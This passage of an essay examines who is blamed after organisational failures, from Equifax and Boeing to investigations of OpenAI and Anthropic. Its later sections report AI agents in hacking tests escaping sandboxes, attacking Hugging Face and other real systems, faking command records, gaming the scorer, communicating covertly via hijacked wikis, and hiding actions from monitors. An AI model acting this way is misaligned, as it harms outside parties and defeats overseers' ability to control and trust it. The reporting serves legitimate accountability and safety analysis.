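Richard Smith, who had just retired as chief executive of Equifax, told a House subcommittee in October 2017 that "the human error" was one individual's failure to tell others to apply the repair, according to HCAMag's *CEO resigned over identity theft scandal*. Most people remembered the individual, but Smith also blamed technology, and his apology covered the whole company. In *Prepared Testimony of Richard F Smith* (2017), he conceded that Equifax had not lived up to its responsibility to protect people's data.

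HCAMag called the "single employee" Smith mentioned an IT technician, which may be wrong. Congressional investigators later reported that Equifax dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior vice president with nearly 400 staff, the day before Smith testified, for not forwarding an email about the flaw. If Smith meant Payne, the employee was a fairly senior manager. Payne told the investigators that it made no sense to rely on someone at his level to pass alerts to people several layers below him.

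The investigators' other findings support Payne. Equifax required staff to repair critical flaws within 48 hours, but an employee who knew where the company used Apache Struts was not on the mailing list for the warning. Senior security managers did not regularly attend the monthly meetings about new threats. The head of security reported to the company's chief lawyer, while the staff responsible for repairs reported to the chief information officer. Smith had identified a real cause, since one forwarded email might have prevented the theft, but a company that relies on one person to forward warnings will eventually miss one.

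Equifax's chief information officer and chief security officer retired, as did Smith, according to eWeek. Of the four, Equifax dismissed only Payne. The difference matters because executives who retire generally keep their pensions and any shares they have already earned. Prosecutors won convictions against two Equifax employees, but for trading on knowledge of the breach before it became public.

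### Boeing and the only man on trial

After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, at first suggested that the pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures. A House committee later blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the plane.

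Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial. He worked on flight simulators and recommended to the FAA what training pilots would need, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, though news reports often called him a test pilot. Prosecutors alleged that he had misled the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The FAA then required only brief computer-based training. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*. The jury acquitted Forkner of all four charges in under two hours.

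Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him they had made the software more powerful. Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer, thought Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but also called him "a scapegoat". The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* criticises prosecutors for pursuing a mid-level employee while senior officers and directors escaped.

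The acquittal does not prove that anyone more senior committed a crime. Prosecutors had a chat message in which Forkner wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but they have never disclosed anything comparable from an executive. The executives may have known less than he did, or they may just have put less in writing.

Boeing's board removed Muilenburg in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in pension benefits and shares. In 2022 he paid a $1 million fine over misleading statements to investors, without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing had agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution, according to Plane & Pilot's *Boeing Test Pilot Found Not Guilty For His Role in MCAS Fiasco*, although most of that was compensation to airlines. When shareholders sued the directors, insurers paid the settlement.

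### Uber's security chief

Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, is one of very few executives convicted over a company's response to a hack. In 2016, while the FTC was already investigating Uber's security, hackers stole data on 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000, and they signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber didn't tell the FTC or its customers. A new chief executive found out in 2017, fired Sullivan and a company lawyer, and made the theft public.

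A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of helping to conceal a serious crime. He received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). He then argued that prosecutors should have had to prove a closer link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation, as some other appeals courts require. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), so the conviction stands.

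In this case an executive, Sullivan, was penalized. Witnesses testified that he had told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, about the hackers, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

Sullivan's crime was hiding the theft, and he would probably have faced no charges if he had reported it, which gives security chiefs a reason to report early. Those who believe he was tried for being hacked may instead keep quiet or refuse the job. Prosecutors will probably keep charging people with deception more often than with carelessness, because they can identify who made a false statement and when, while ten people may share responsibility for a bad budget.

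### What research shows about who is punished

Senior people probably leave less often than these famous cases suggest, because journalists and legislators pay most attention when the harm is enormous or a well-known executive is involved. Few case studies are written about companies that quietly dismiss two engineers after a small failure.

The economists Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin tracked all 2,206 people whom US authorities named as responsible in 788 enforcement actions over false financial statements between 1978 and 2006. Of these, 93 per cent had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement period, and 28 per cent faced criminal charges. Punishment is common once the authorities have named somebody, but the study does not show how many responsible executives they never named. False accounts are also usually the work of executives themselves, so they are easier to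 trace to company leaders than safety failures are.

Hemang Desai and two colleagues compared companies that corrected their published earnings in 1997 or 1998 with others of similar age, size and industry. Within two years, 60 per cent of the correcting companies had lost at least one top manager, against 35 per cent of the others. On these figures, more than half of the correcting companies that lost a top manager might have lost one anyway, so a departure after a scandal is not necessarily a punishment.

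Power also affects who loses their job. In a 1992 study of semiconductor companies, William Boeker found that when results were poor, powerful chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs and their deputies were more likely to. The study concerned poor results rather than misconduct, but the temptation to dismiss a deputy instead is much the same. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that female financial advisers in America were 20 per cent more likely than male advisers to lose their jobs after misconduct. The gap was smaller at firms with more female managers, which suggests that it matters who makes the decision.

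None of these studies compares an engineer's chance of dismissal with an executive's after the same safety failure. To do that, researchers would need a list of failures, including those that newspapers never reported, and a record of what happened to everyone whose decisions contributed.

### What each sanction does

A company that wants to prevent another failure has to consider how a sanction will affect the recipient and what colleagues will be willing to report afterwards. The comparison below rests mostly on reasoning, since hardly anyone has tested these sanctions against one another.

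| Consequence | Likely effect on behaviour | Likely effect on candour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps someone who did not know what to do, but cannot make up for too few staff or an impossible deadline | Small, unless colleagues see it as a humiliation |
| Reassignment | Removes someone from dangerous work quickly, but may only move a reckless person elsewhere | Small if pay and rank stay the same |
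| Loss of decision rights | Stops someone from making the same kind of decision alone | Small for most staff, though executives may hide problems to keep their power |
| Clawback | Reduces the reward for taking risks, mainly for people with large bonuses | Gives executives a reason to delay bad news, unless early disclosure protects some of the money |
| Dismissal | Stops that person and warns others, but the company loses what the person knew | Large, especially if the reasons are secret, as with the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 |
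| Public censure | Warns future employers, and can reach people who are rich or have already left | Makes witnesses guarded, but shows staff that leaders face criticism too |

Clawbacks deter less than they appear to. Suppose an executive can earn an extra $10 million by rushing a launch, with a 10 per cent chance that an inquiry will expose this and the company will take the money back. Her expected gain is still $9 million, and at worst she ends up where she started. To deter her with money alone, the company would have to be able to take more than $100 million. Few companies can do that, so clawbacks work better when discovery is more likely or when the executive also risks losing something else she values, such as her job.

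The Wells Fargo board was more lenient towards leaders who had raised concerns. This is worth copying because it gave future regional managers a reason to speak up, but it only works if managers know about it beforehand. The leniency should also depend on when leaders raised their concerns and with whom, or people will use mild complaints in old emails to claim it.

Removing someone's decision rights may be the most underused of these sanctions. A board can do it within a day, and on weaker evidence than it would need to dismiss someone, because the measure mainly protects other people. For instance, if a research director restarted a dangerous test too soon, the board could require a second signature on her restarts during the inquiry. Wells Fargo similarly reduced the power of its top job when it separated the posts of chairman and chief executive.

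### Can an executive be a scapegoat?

Sacking an executive can be scapegoating too, even if the executive is guilty, when it persuades everyone that the problem has gone. A successor who inherits the same bonus plan, deadlines and staffing has the same reasons to make the same decision.

Boeing replaced Muilenburg with David Calhoun, who had been on its board for a decade. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and US accident investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. The accident showed that changing the chief executive had not made Boeing safe, though it does not prove that the same pressures contributed, because the fault was of a different kind from the software fault in the earlier crashes.

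Wells Fargo is a more mixed case. The House Financial Services Committee criticised the board in a staff report for replacing Stumpf with Timothy Sloan, who had been at the bank for 29 years. But a month before Stumpf resigned, the bank had announced that it would end its sales goals, and in January 2017 it introduced bonuses based on customer service. These changes addressed the cause that the directors later identified, regardless of who was chief executive. They did not fix everything, and in 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped the bank from growing until it improved its risk management, a restriction that lasted until 2025.

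Boards still have good reasons to dismiss a reckless executive. Dismissal itself changes incentives somewhat, because the successor has seen what happened to the last person. An executive who built a bad bonus plan is also unlikely to be the best person to abolish it. But a board that announces a dismissal should be able to say what will be different for the next person in the job. At an AI developer, that might be a later launch date, more people on call at weekends, or a bonus that no longer depends on the release.

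## How can a company investigate its own leaders?

A board needs reliable facts before it dismisses an executive, but the people who gather those facts often work for that executive. They have a conflict of interest because they have a duty to find out what happened, and their findings may harm their boss.

This conflict can distort an inquiry even if nobody lies. Suppose a chief executive orders a dangerous test to restart, and later commissions the inquiry into what went wrong. He asks for a report on the technical causes because repairs are urgent, and puts the head of infrastructure in charge because she knows the systems. When he checks the draft for accuracy, he changes "managers should have waited" to "a longer pause could have helped". He could defend each choice, but together they ensure that nobody examines his order.

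### Who should control the inquiry?

Directors who don't work for the company and took no part in the decisions under review should appoint the investigators, and they should avoid law firms that rely on the company for business. The law firm Jenner & Block had worked for GM for years before its chairman, Anton Valukas, investigated GM's ignition switches. That relationship made his findings easier for critics to dismiss.

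The investigators should report to those directors, not through the company's general counsel, who usually reports to the chief executive and may have advised on the decisions under investigation.

An inquiry needs limits or it would never end, but investigators can rarely tell at the start where the important decisions were made. They should be free to follow the evidence to earlier dates and other departments. If the directors refuse to widen the inquiry, they should do so in writing, so a regulator or a later board can see what the investigators wanted to examine.

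On the first day of an inquiry, the directors should have automatic deletion switched off and hire an outside firm to copy the accounts and phones of everyone who may have made a relevant decision. Investigators should not have to rely on executives to hand over their own messages, because an executive who controls the archive can weaken an inquiry just by answering requests slowly.

The investigators should establish facts and leave penalties to others. Directors should decide what happens to executives. Until the inquiry ends, managers should need the directors' consent to dismiss a witness. Otherwise, an executive could dismiss people whose evidence counts against him.

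Directors should decide what they will publish before they know the findings. A company has good reasons to withhold some details, such as a flaw it has not yet repaired or a junior employee's name. But outsiders can't tell whether a particular detail was withheld for a good reason. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the Hugging Face breach, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. A retired judge could read the full text of such a report and check that each deletion fits a reason the directors had agreed on beforehand.

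### What does legal privilege protect?

The leading American case on privilege in internal investigations began when the drug company Upjohn learned that a foreign subsidiary had made payments to government officials. Its general counsel sent questionnaires to managers abroad, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees at any level tell the company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. The lower court had limited privilege to what was said by the senior people who would act on the advice.

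Privilege protects the conversation with the lawyer, but not the facts discussed in it. Suppose an engineer tells the company's lawyer that she warned a research director about an escaped agent. Someone suing the company generally can't get the lawyer's notes, but can ask her under oath whether she gave the warning. Her original message to the director does not become privileged when a lawyer later collects it.

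The privilege belongs to the company, so before interviewing an engineer, the company's lawyer should give what American lawyers call an Upjohn warning. He explains that he represents the company and not her, and that the company alone can decide to waive privilege and give her statement to others, including prosecutors. He usually also asks her to keep the conversation confidential, although she remains free to report the underlying facts to the authorities. She may then reasonably want her own lawyer. Senior executives often have one at the company's expense, and a fair company would pay for hers as well.

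Privilege can also hide how well the investigators did their job. GM published Valukas's report, but in 2015 a federal judge allowed it to withhold his team's interview notes from people suing over the switches. Readers of the report can't see how hard his team pressed senior executives before concluding that they did not know about the defect.

Running an investigation through lawyers does not guarantee that it stays confidential. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, a court ordered the bank to give plaintiffs suing it a report by the security firm Mandiant. Capital One's lawyers had arranged the work, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report anyway for business reasons. An AI developer that runs an ordinary engineering post-mortem through a law firm may therefore keep the findings from its own engineers and still have to hand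 them over in a lawsuit.

The case for privilege is that without it, lawyers would advise companies to investigate less and write down less. A reasonable compromise is to publish the facts and the main evidence for them, and put the advice on whether the company broke the law in a separate, private document. Company lawyers may resist, since publishing some material can weaken the claim to keep the rest private. The independent directors should decide whether to publish, because the general counsel may be protecting colleagues as well as the company.

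### Why should criticised people see a draft?

When investigators make a mistake, the person they criticise is often the first to notice. For example, the logs may indicate that a director opened a warning, but she knows that she was on a plane at the time and her assistant was reading her email.

Maxwellisation, the British term for showing people draft criticism of them, is named after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court over a damaging report by government inspectors. A British statutory inquiry may not publish significant criticism of someone until it has sent that person a warning letter and allowed a reasonable time to respond.

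Executives may use their reply to a draft report to rewrite it. Investigators should show people only the passages about them, with the evidence, and set a deadline of perhaps two weeks for replies. Investigators should also keep control of the wording and record any objection they reject. Engineers need the same right to reply as executives, or the final report will correct only the errors about executives.

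### WilmerHale's review of Altman's removal

OpenAI has commissioned an investigation that concerned its chief executive. The board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, employees revolted, and within days the company agreed to take him back under a largely new board. On 8 December, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

WilmerHale held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The firm looked into complaints that had reached the old board as well as issues it identified itself, so it had some freedom to widen its scope.

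The lawyers found that the old directors had removed Altman without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns. This made the decision hard to defend, though it does not show that the directors were wrong about him.

The new board was not in a neutral position either. The company had decided to rehire Altman on 21 November, before the review began, so a damning report would have meant reversing that decision and risking another revolt. Adam D'Angelo's company Quora and a start-up run by the board's chair, Bret Taylor, also had chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. D'Angelo had been on the old board too, so he was considering a review of a decision he had taken part in. None of this proves bias, but a committee without such connections would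 have been more convincing.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. The summary attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open the main question of whether removing him was wise. The new board expressed full confidence in him without disclosing what he had done to lose the old directors' trust.

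*New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes later reports that two of OpenAI's most senior people, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, had doubted whether Altman should lead the company to artificial general intelligence. The summary does not mention their doubts, so readers could not tell whether WilmerHale had heard them and found them unpersuasive. The committee could have described the disputed conduct and the evidence on each side without releasing any interview notes.

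### OpenAI's breach inquiry and the German wiki

OpenAI's managers ran the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI did not name an outside law firm in its July announcement. CrowdStrike's main job was to validate findings, which is useful but lets the company choose the questions. OpenAI has not said that the committee hired investigators or interviewed anyone itself. The investigation also went to the Safety Advisory Group for review, but some of its members may have made decisions that deserved examination.

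The limits of this arrangement became clearer on 4 September, nine days after OpenAI published its report. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap ways of cheating on tasks and hiding what they did. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation.

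OpenAI replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". This denial is narrower than the allegation because it covers only the legal team, and "the incident" may not include the wider pattern of activity that some investigators wanted to study. But the sources were anonymous, and the article does not report what the lawyers said. A lawyer could sensibly have advised finishing one inquiry before starting another, and a frustrated investigator might describe that advice as resistance. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, went further than the Reuters article and wrote that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet.

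OpenAI also said that the wiki did not belong in the report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. However, the report describes agents that built a web proxy on Hugging Face's site in May, even though OpenAI had no evidence linking them to the July breach and called their work unrelated. That episode at least involved the same victim, but the wiki is just as relevant to whether leaders should have noticed in May that agents were finding ways to communicate.

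Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that, within a week of the Reuters article, independent investigators had traced the agents' messages to more than ten other sites. OpenAI said its broader review had found nothing else as serious as the breach. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him. According to Nolan, OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, but did not reveal when it had learned about the wiki. Without a standard, OpenAI could choose whether to disclose the incident, so its leaders still need to explain why they waited.

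### Anthropic's review of its own tests

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the breach. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The company stopped its hacking tests on the first day of the review, identified all three incidents by the next day, and published its account on 30 July. An outside investigator might have needed that week to agree on access to the records.

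Anthropic conducted the review with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, so both had an interest in how the review explained it. Anthropic avoided this problem by treating the review as a blameless post-mortem and approaching repairs as if it alone were responsible. This approach is generous to Irregular and probably helped the two companies cooperate, but the account leaves out who was supposed to check the connection.

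Anthropic's explanation of the incidents became less flattering over time. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but warned that details might change. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A company that publishes such corrections deserves some credit for honesty, but the corrections also show why early conclusions from a self-investigation should be treated as provisional.

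The August account contains several clues to senior decisions. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty ones. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month. It also began a company-wide security effort that eventually involved about 150 product engineers. Anthropic admitted that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Its leaders were clearly able to slow the company down for safety, but Anthropic did not say who had set the earlier pace or why outside tests were not a priority. An inquiry into the leaders' decisions would ask both questions.

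In a letter to Anthropic, Representative Greg Casar wrote that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic called its review proactive. That is partly fair, because the two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, but Anthropic began the search only after a competitor's failure.

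| Design choice | WilmerHale review | OpenAI's breach inquiry | Anthropic's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A law firm hired by a board committee | Management, with outside advisers | Management, with the contractor involved |
| Who oversaw it | The same board committee | A board committee | Not disclosed |
| Scope | The removal, and issues the lawyers identified themselves | The breach and its technical lessons | Test runs that might have reached the internet |
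| Treatment of senior decisions | The main subject | Brief remarks on what some leaders did not know | No individual decisions examined |
| Publication | A short summary | A long technical report, with a review of process still to come | Detailed posts, revised over several weeks |

The review most independent of management published the least. The two company-run inquiries gave outsiders far more detail, but mostly about the models.

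### Running two inquiries

A developer can combine Anthropic's speed with an independent look at its leaders by running a technical learning review and a board inquiry separately. It could work like this:

1. On the first day, security staff preserve the records, including executives' messages, and notify the independent directors without going through the chief executive.
2. Engineers start the learning review. They look for causes and repairs, identify people only by function, and recommend no discipline. They also list any decisions made above their level, such as who approved a restart, without trying to judge them.
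3. Within a week, the directors decide whether to open an inquiry into senior decisions. They must open one if the failure harmed outsiders or if staff had warned of the danger beforehand. Because the rule is automatic, nobody has to accuse the chief executive to get an inquiry started.
4. Outside lawyers and an independent technical expert conduct that inquiry. They receive the logs and timeline from the learning review but hold their own interviews, after an Upjohn warning.
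5. The people they criticise answer the draft. The directors then decide on any discipline for executives and publish the findings under the rules they set at the start.

The learning review's interview notes should stay out of the board inquiry, except where they contain evidence that someone caused harm deliberately. Even with this rule, the company can't promise witnesses complete secrecy.

Under this design, OpenAI could still have published its technical report in August. The directors would also have had to open a second inquiry, because the breach had harmed an outside company. That inquiry could have examined who received the advice of 27 June and who approved the July restart. It could also have covered the wiki, because its scope would not have depended on which company the agents had attacked.

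A company that trains frontier models can afford an investigation, though some executives will object to the cost. As a rough illustration, five lawyers working 50 hours a week for ten weeks at $1,500 an hour would cost $3.75 million, which is a lot for a small company. For a minor failure, the directors could hire a single investigator for two weeks.

Delay is also a fair concern, since WilmerHale's inquiry took three months and Valukas's about 70 days. Repairs don't have to wait for the board inquiry, because the learning review covers them, and the directors can suspend an executive's decision rights in the meantime. They should set a date for an interim report so that the inquiry can't drag on until people lose interest.

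A board's dependence on management is harder to fix. Directors get most of their information from executives, often know less about the technology, and may owe their seats to the chief executive. They can reduce this dependence with their own budget and technical adviser, and the right to speak to any employee without a manager present. But if the directors ignored warnings, they can't credibly judge their own conduct. The investigators should then be free to publish their findings about the board without its approval, and to give the evidence to a regulator.

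## What can invited outside reviewers establish?

A board that knows less about AI than its executives can let outside experts examine the evidence. In August 2026, three outside researchers working at OpenAI's offices finished a review of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They learned a lot about why the agents attacked, but very little about why people had let the tests continue, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

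### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explained in unusual detail how they had worked and what they might have missed. Two of them worked for METR, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that they had used about $400,000 worth.

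On 28 July, METR published an outline of the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, according to its *Updates*. The next day, METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resembled questions in the outline, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Asking about a wider pattern might have brought the German wiki to light sooner.

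The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which included the alarm of 27 June, but virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. The researchers asked to speak to OpenAI staff investigating the incident, and spoke to nine in some depth about the agents and the data.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice because the data had gaps. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. That kind of search can miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for any transcripts that mentioned the main board and supplied 1,196, some of which the researchers already had.

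The researchers then took 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. This is a good check, because a missing group of agents would have left messages that matched no transcript. An investigator could check an executive's email archive the same way, by sampling the executive's emails from colleagues' inboxes and looking for them in the archive. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the researchers could not search its systems themselves.

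### What they found out about the agents

About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how the test generated its "flags", the codes that prove a successful break-in, and could produce the right one for any exercise. But they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

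Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined in anyway. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of commands. All the fakes the researchers found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them was about the scorer rather than people.

Several of these findings trace back to staff decisions, such as launching tens of thousands of agents at once. The researchers also described the agents' instructions, which OpenAI's own report had not done. The agents were instructed to use one particular weakness in each program and warned that other methods would fail, so OpenAI's staff had not asked for cheating. However, a rule about how to solve an exercise is much narrower than an order to stay inside the sandbox.

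OpenAI trained the agents to collaborate, which could explain why they followed each other's requests. An inquiry into people's decisions would have asked who chose that training and whether anyone had considered how it might affect a hacking test.

### Using AI to read the logs

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. Even at a million tokens each, all 1,300 transcripts would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read.

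The researchers therefore had AI agents search the material and pick out passages for people to check. They had to rely heavily on these agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages that were often hard to follow. The researchers caught some of the agents' mistakes only after some time and expected that others remained. After the report came out, Greenblatt described the agents' work as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

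Wijk and colleagues also found that the analysis agents would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reading, which may have made the attackers look better than they were. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the attackers. The researchers noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

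The message count is fairly reliable because it comes mostly from sorting and counting entries in a file. Conclusions about what most agents were trying to do are less reliable because they depend on which passages the analysis agents chose and how they interpreted them.

An inquiry into executives would involve far less text, so people could read the important messages themselves, with AI helping to find them. But if a model's judgments shift toward the viewpoint of whatever it reads, an executive's email explaining why a restart was safe might bias them. A person should therefore read every message that supports a criticism of someone, along with the surrounding messages.

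### Were the terms too restrictive?

People at OpenAI disagreed about the terms at the time. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI assigned to work with METR and later dismissed, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

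OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report except the general scope and terms of the work. As a safeguard, the researchers could say at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they couldn't describe, and they said it had not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had carried a similar statement. These statements help readers a good deal, because readers then know whether the published evidence is misleadingly incomplete. However, OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. Readers can't tell whether those changes made the report more accurate or just milder.

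The best argument for the arrangement is its speed. The researchers had to decipher a message board, yet they published four weeks after agreeing on the questions. WilmerHale's review of Altman's removal involved no such work and took three months. The company's fear of leaks was also reasonable, because reviewers may later work for a rival and can be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

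The terms suited a quick study of how the agents behaved but would have been inadequate for examining the company. The two are easy to confuse. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to independent reports, but the researchers had never examined whether the company had acted responsibly.

### Reviewers inside the company

OpenAI was already trying a closer arrangement, in which METR and Redwood each had a researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August to test its monitoring system. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified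 this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, while the public got a broad summary in October. This time the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They had studied the monitoring system as it stood up to 21 July, so the full report may contain valuable evidence about how well it worked at the time of the breach.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may also dispute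 a removal in public, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the team to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't end its inspectors' access.

The exception for privileged material could matter a great deal after a failure. If company lawyers interview the executives, much of what the executives say may be privileged, and Anthropic could then keep it out of METR's report.

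In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers freely gave their general conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it might help other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. This was a much broader right than the one it had described in October, so separate terms may have applied. METR honestly disclosed the removals and listed the important evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment".

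Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, fall short of that. The reviewers themselves said in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that their access was not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no reviewer could read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such reviews existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company for voluntarily inviting credible reviewers but says it did not keep Altman's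 promise.

Some of OpenAI's terms would severely limit an inquiry into a failure. Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, which include the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But the terms Mowshowitz quotes forbid it to publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that she had warned a director, and no record survived, OpenAI could keep her statement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could only disclose that OpenAI had declined.

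Other companies should copy one feature of Transluce's agreement. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee, so directors see evidence unedited by managers.

### Minimum terms for examining senior decisions

None of these reviewers set out to judge executives, so leaving executives out was not a failure. A company that wanted outsiders to examine its leaders would have to offer more than any of these arrangements clearly provides.

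| Term | METR and Redwood on the breach | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's November pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Agents' transcripts and messages | Tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Technical records, but no internal chat, according to Von Arx |
| Interviews | Nine researchers | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
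| Scope | Seven agreed questions | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed topics; Transluce can ask for more access |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Anthropic promised to remove only certain kinds of information | OpenAI can request removals; Transluce may not publish on internal models |
| Payment | None, but free use of a model | None to METR | None to Transluce, but free computing |

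Agents' transcripts can't show who approved a restart, so reviewers need internal messages, approvals and signed risk acceptances. Like a board's own investigators, they need copies of these records made outside the executives' control, and private interviews with anyone they choose, including the chief executive. Employees should also be able to approach them without telling the company. METR's staff are experts on AI models, but a team examining executives should also include someone experienced in checking witnesses' accounts against documents, such as a former accident investigator.

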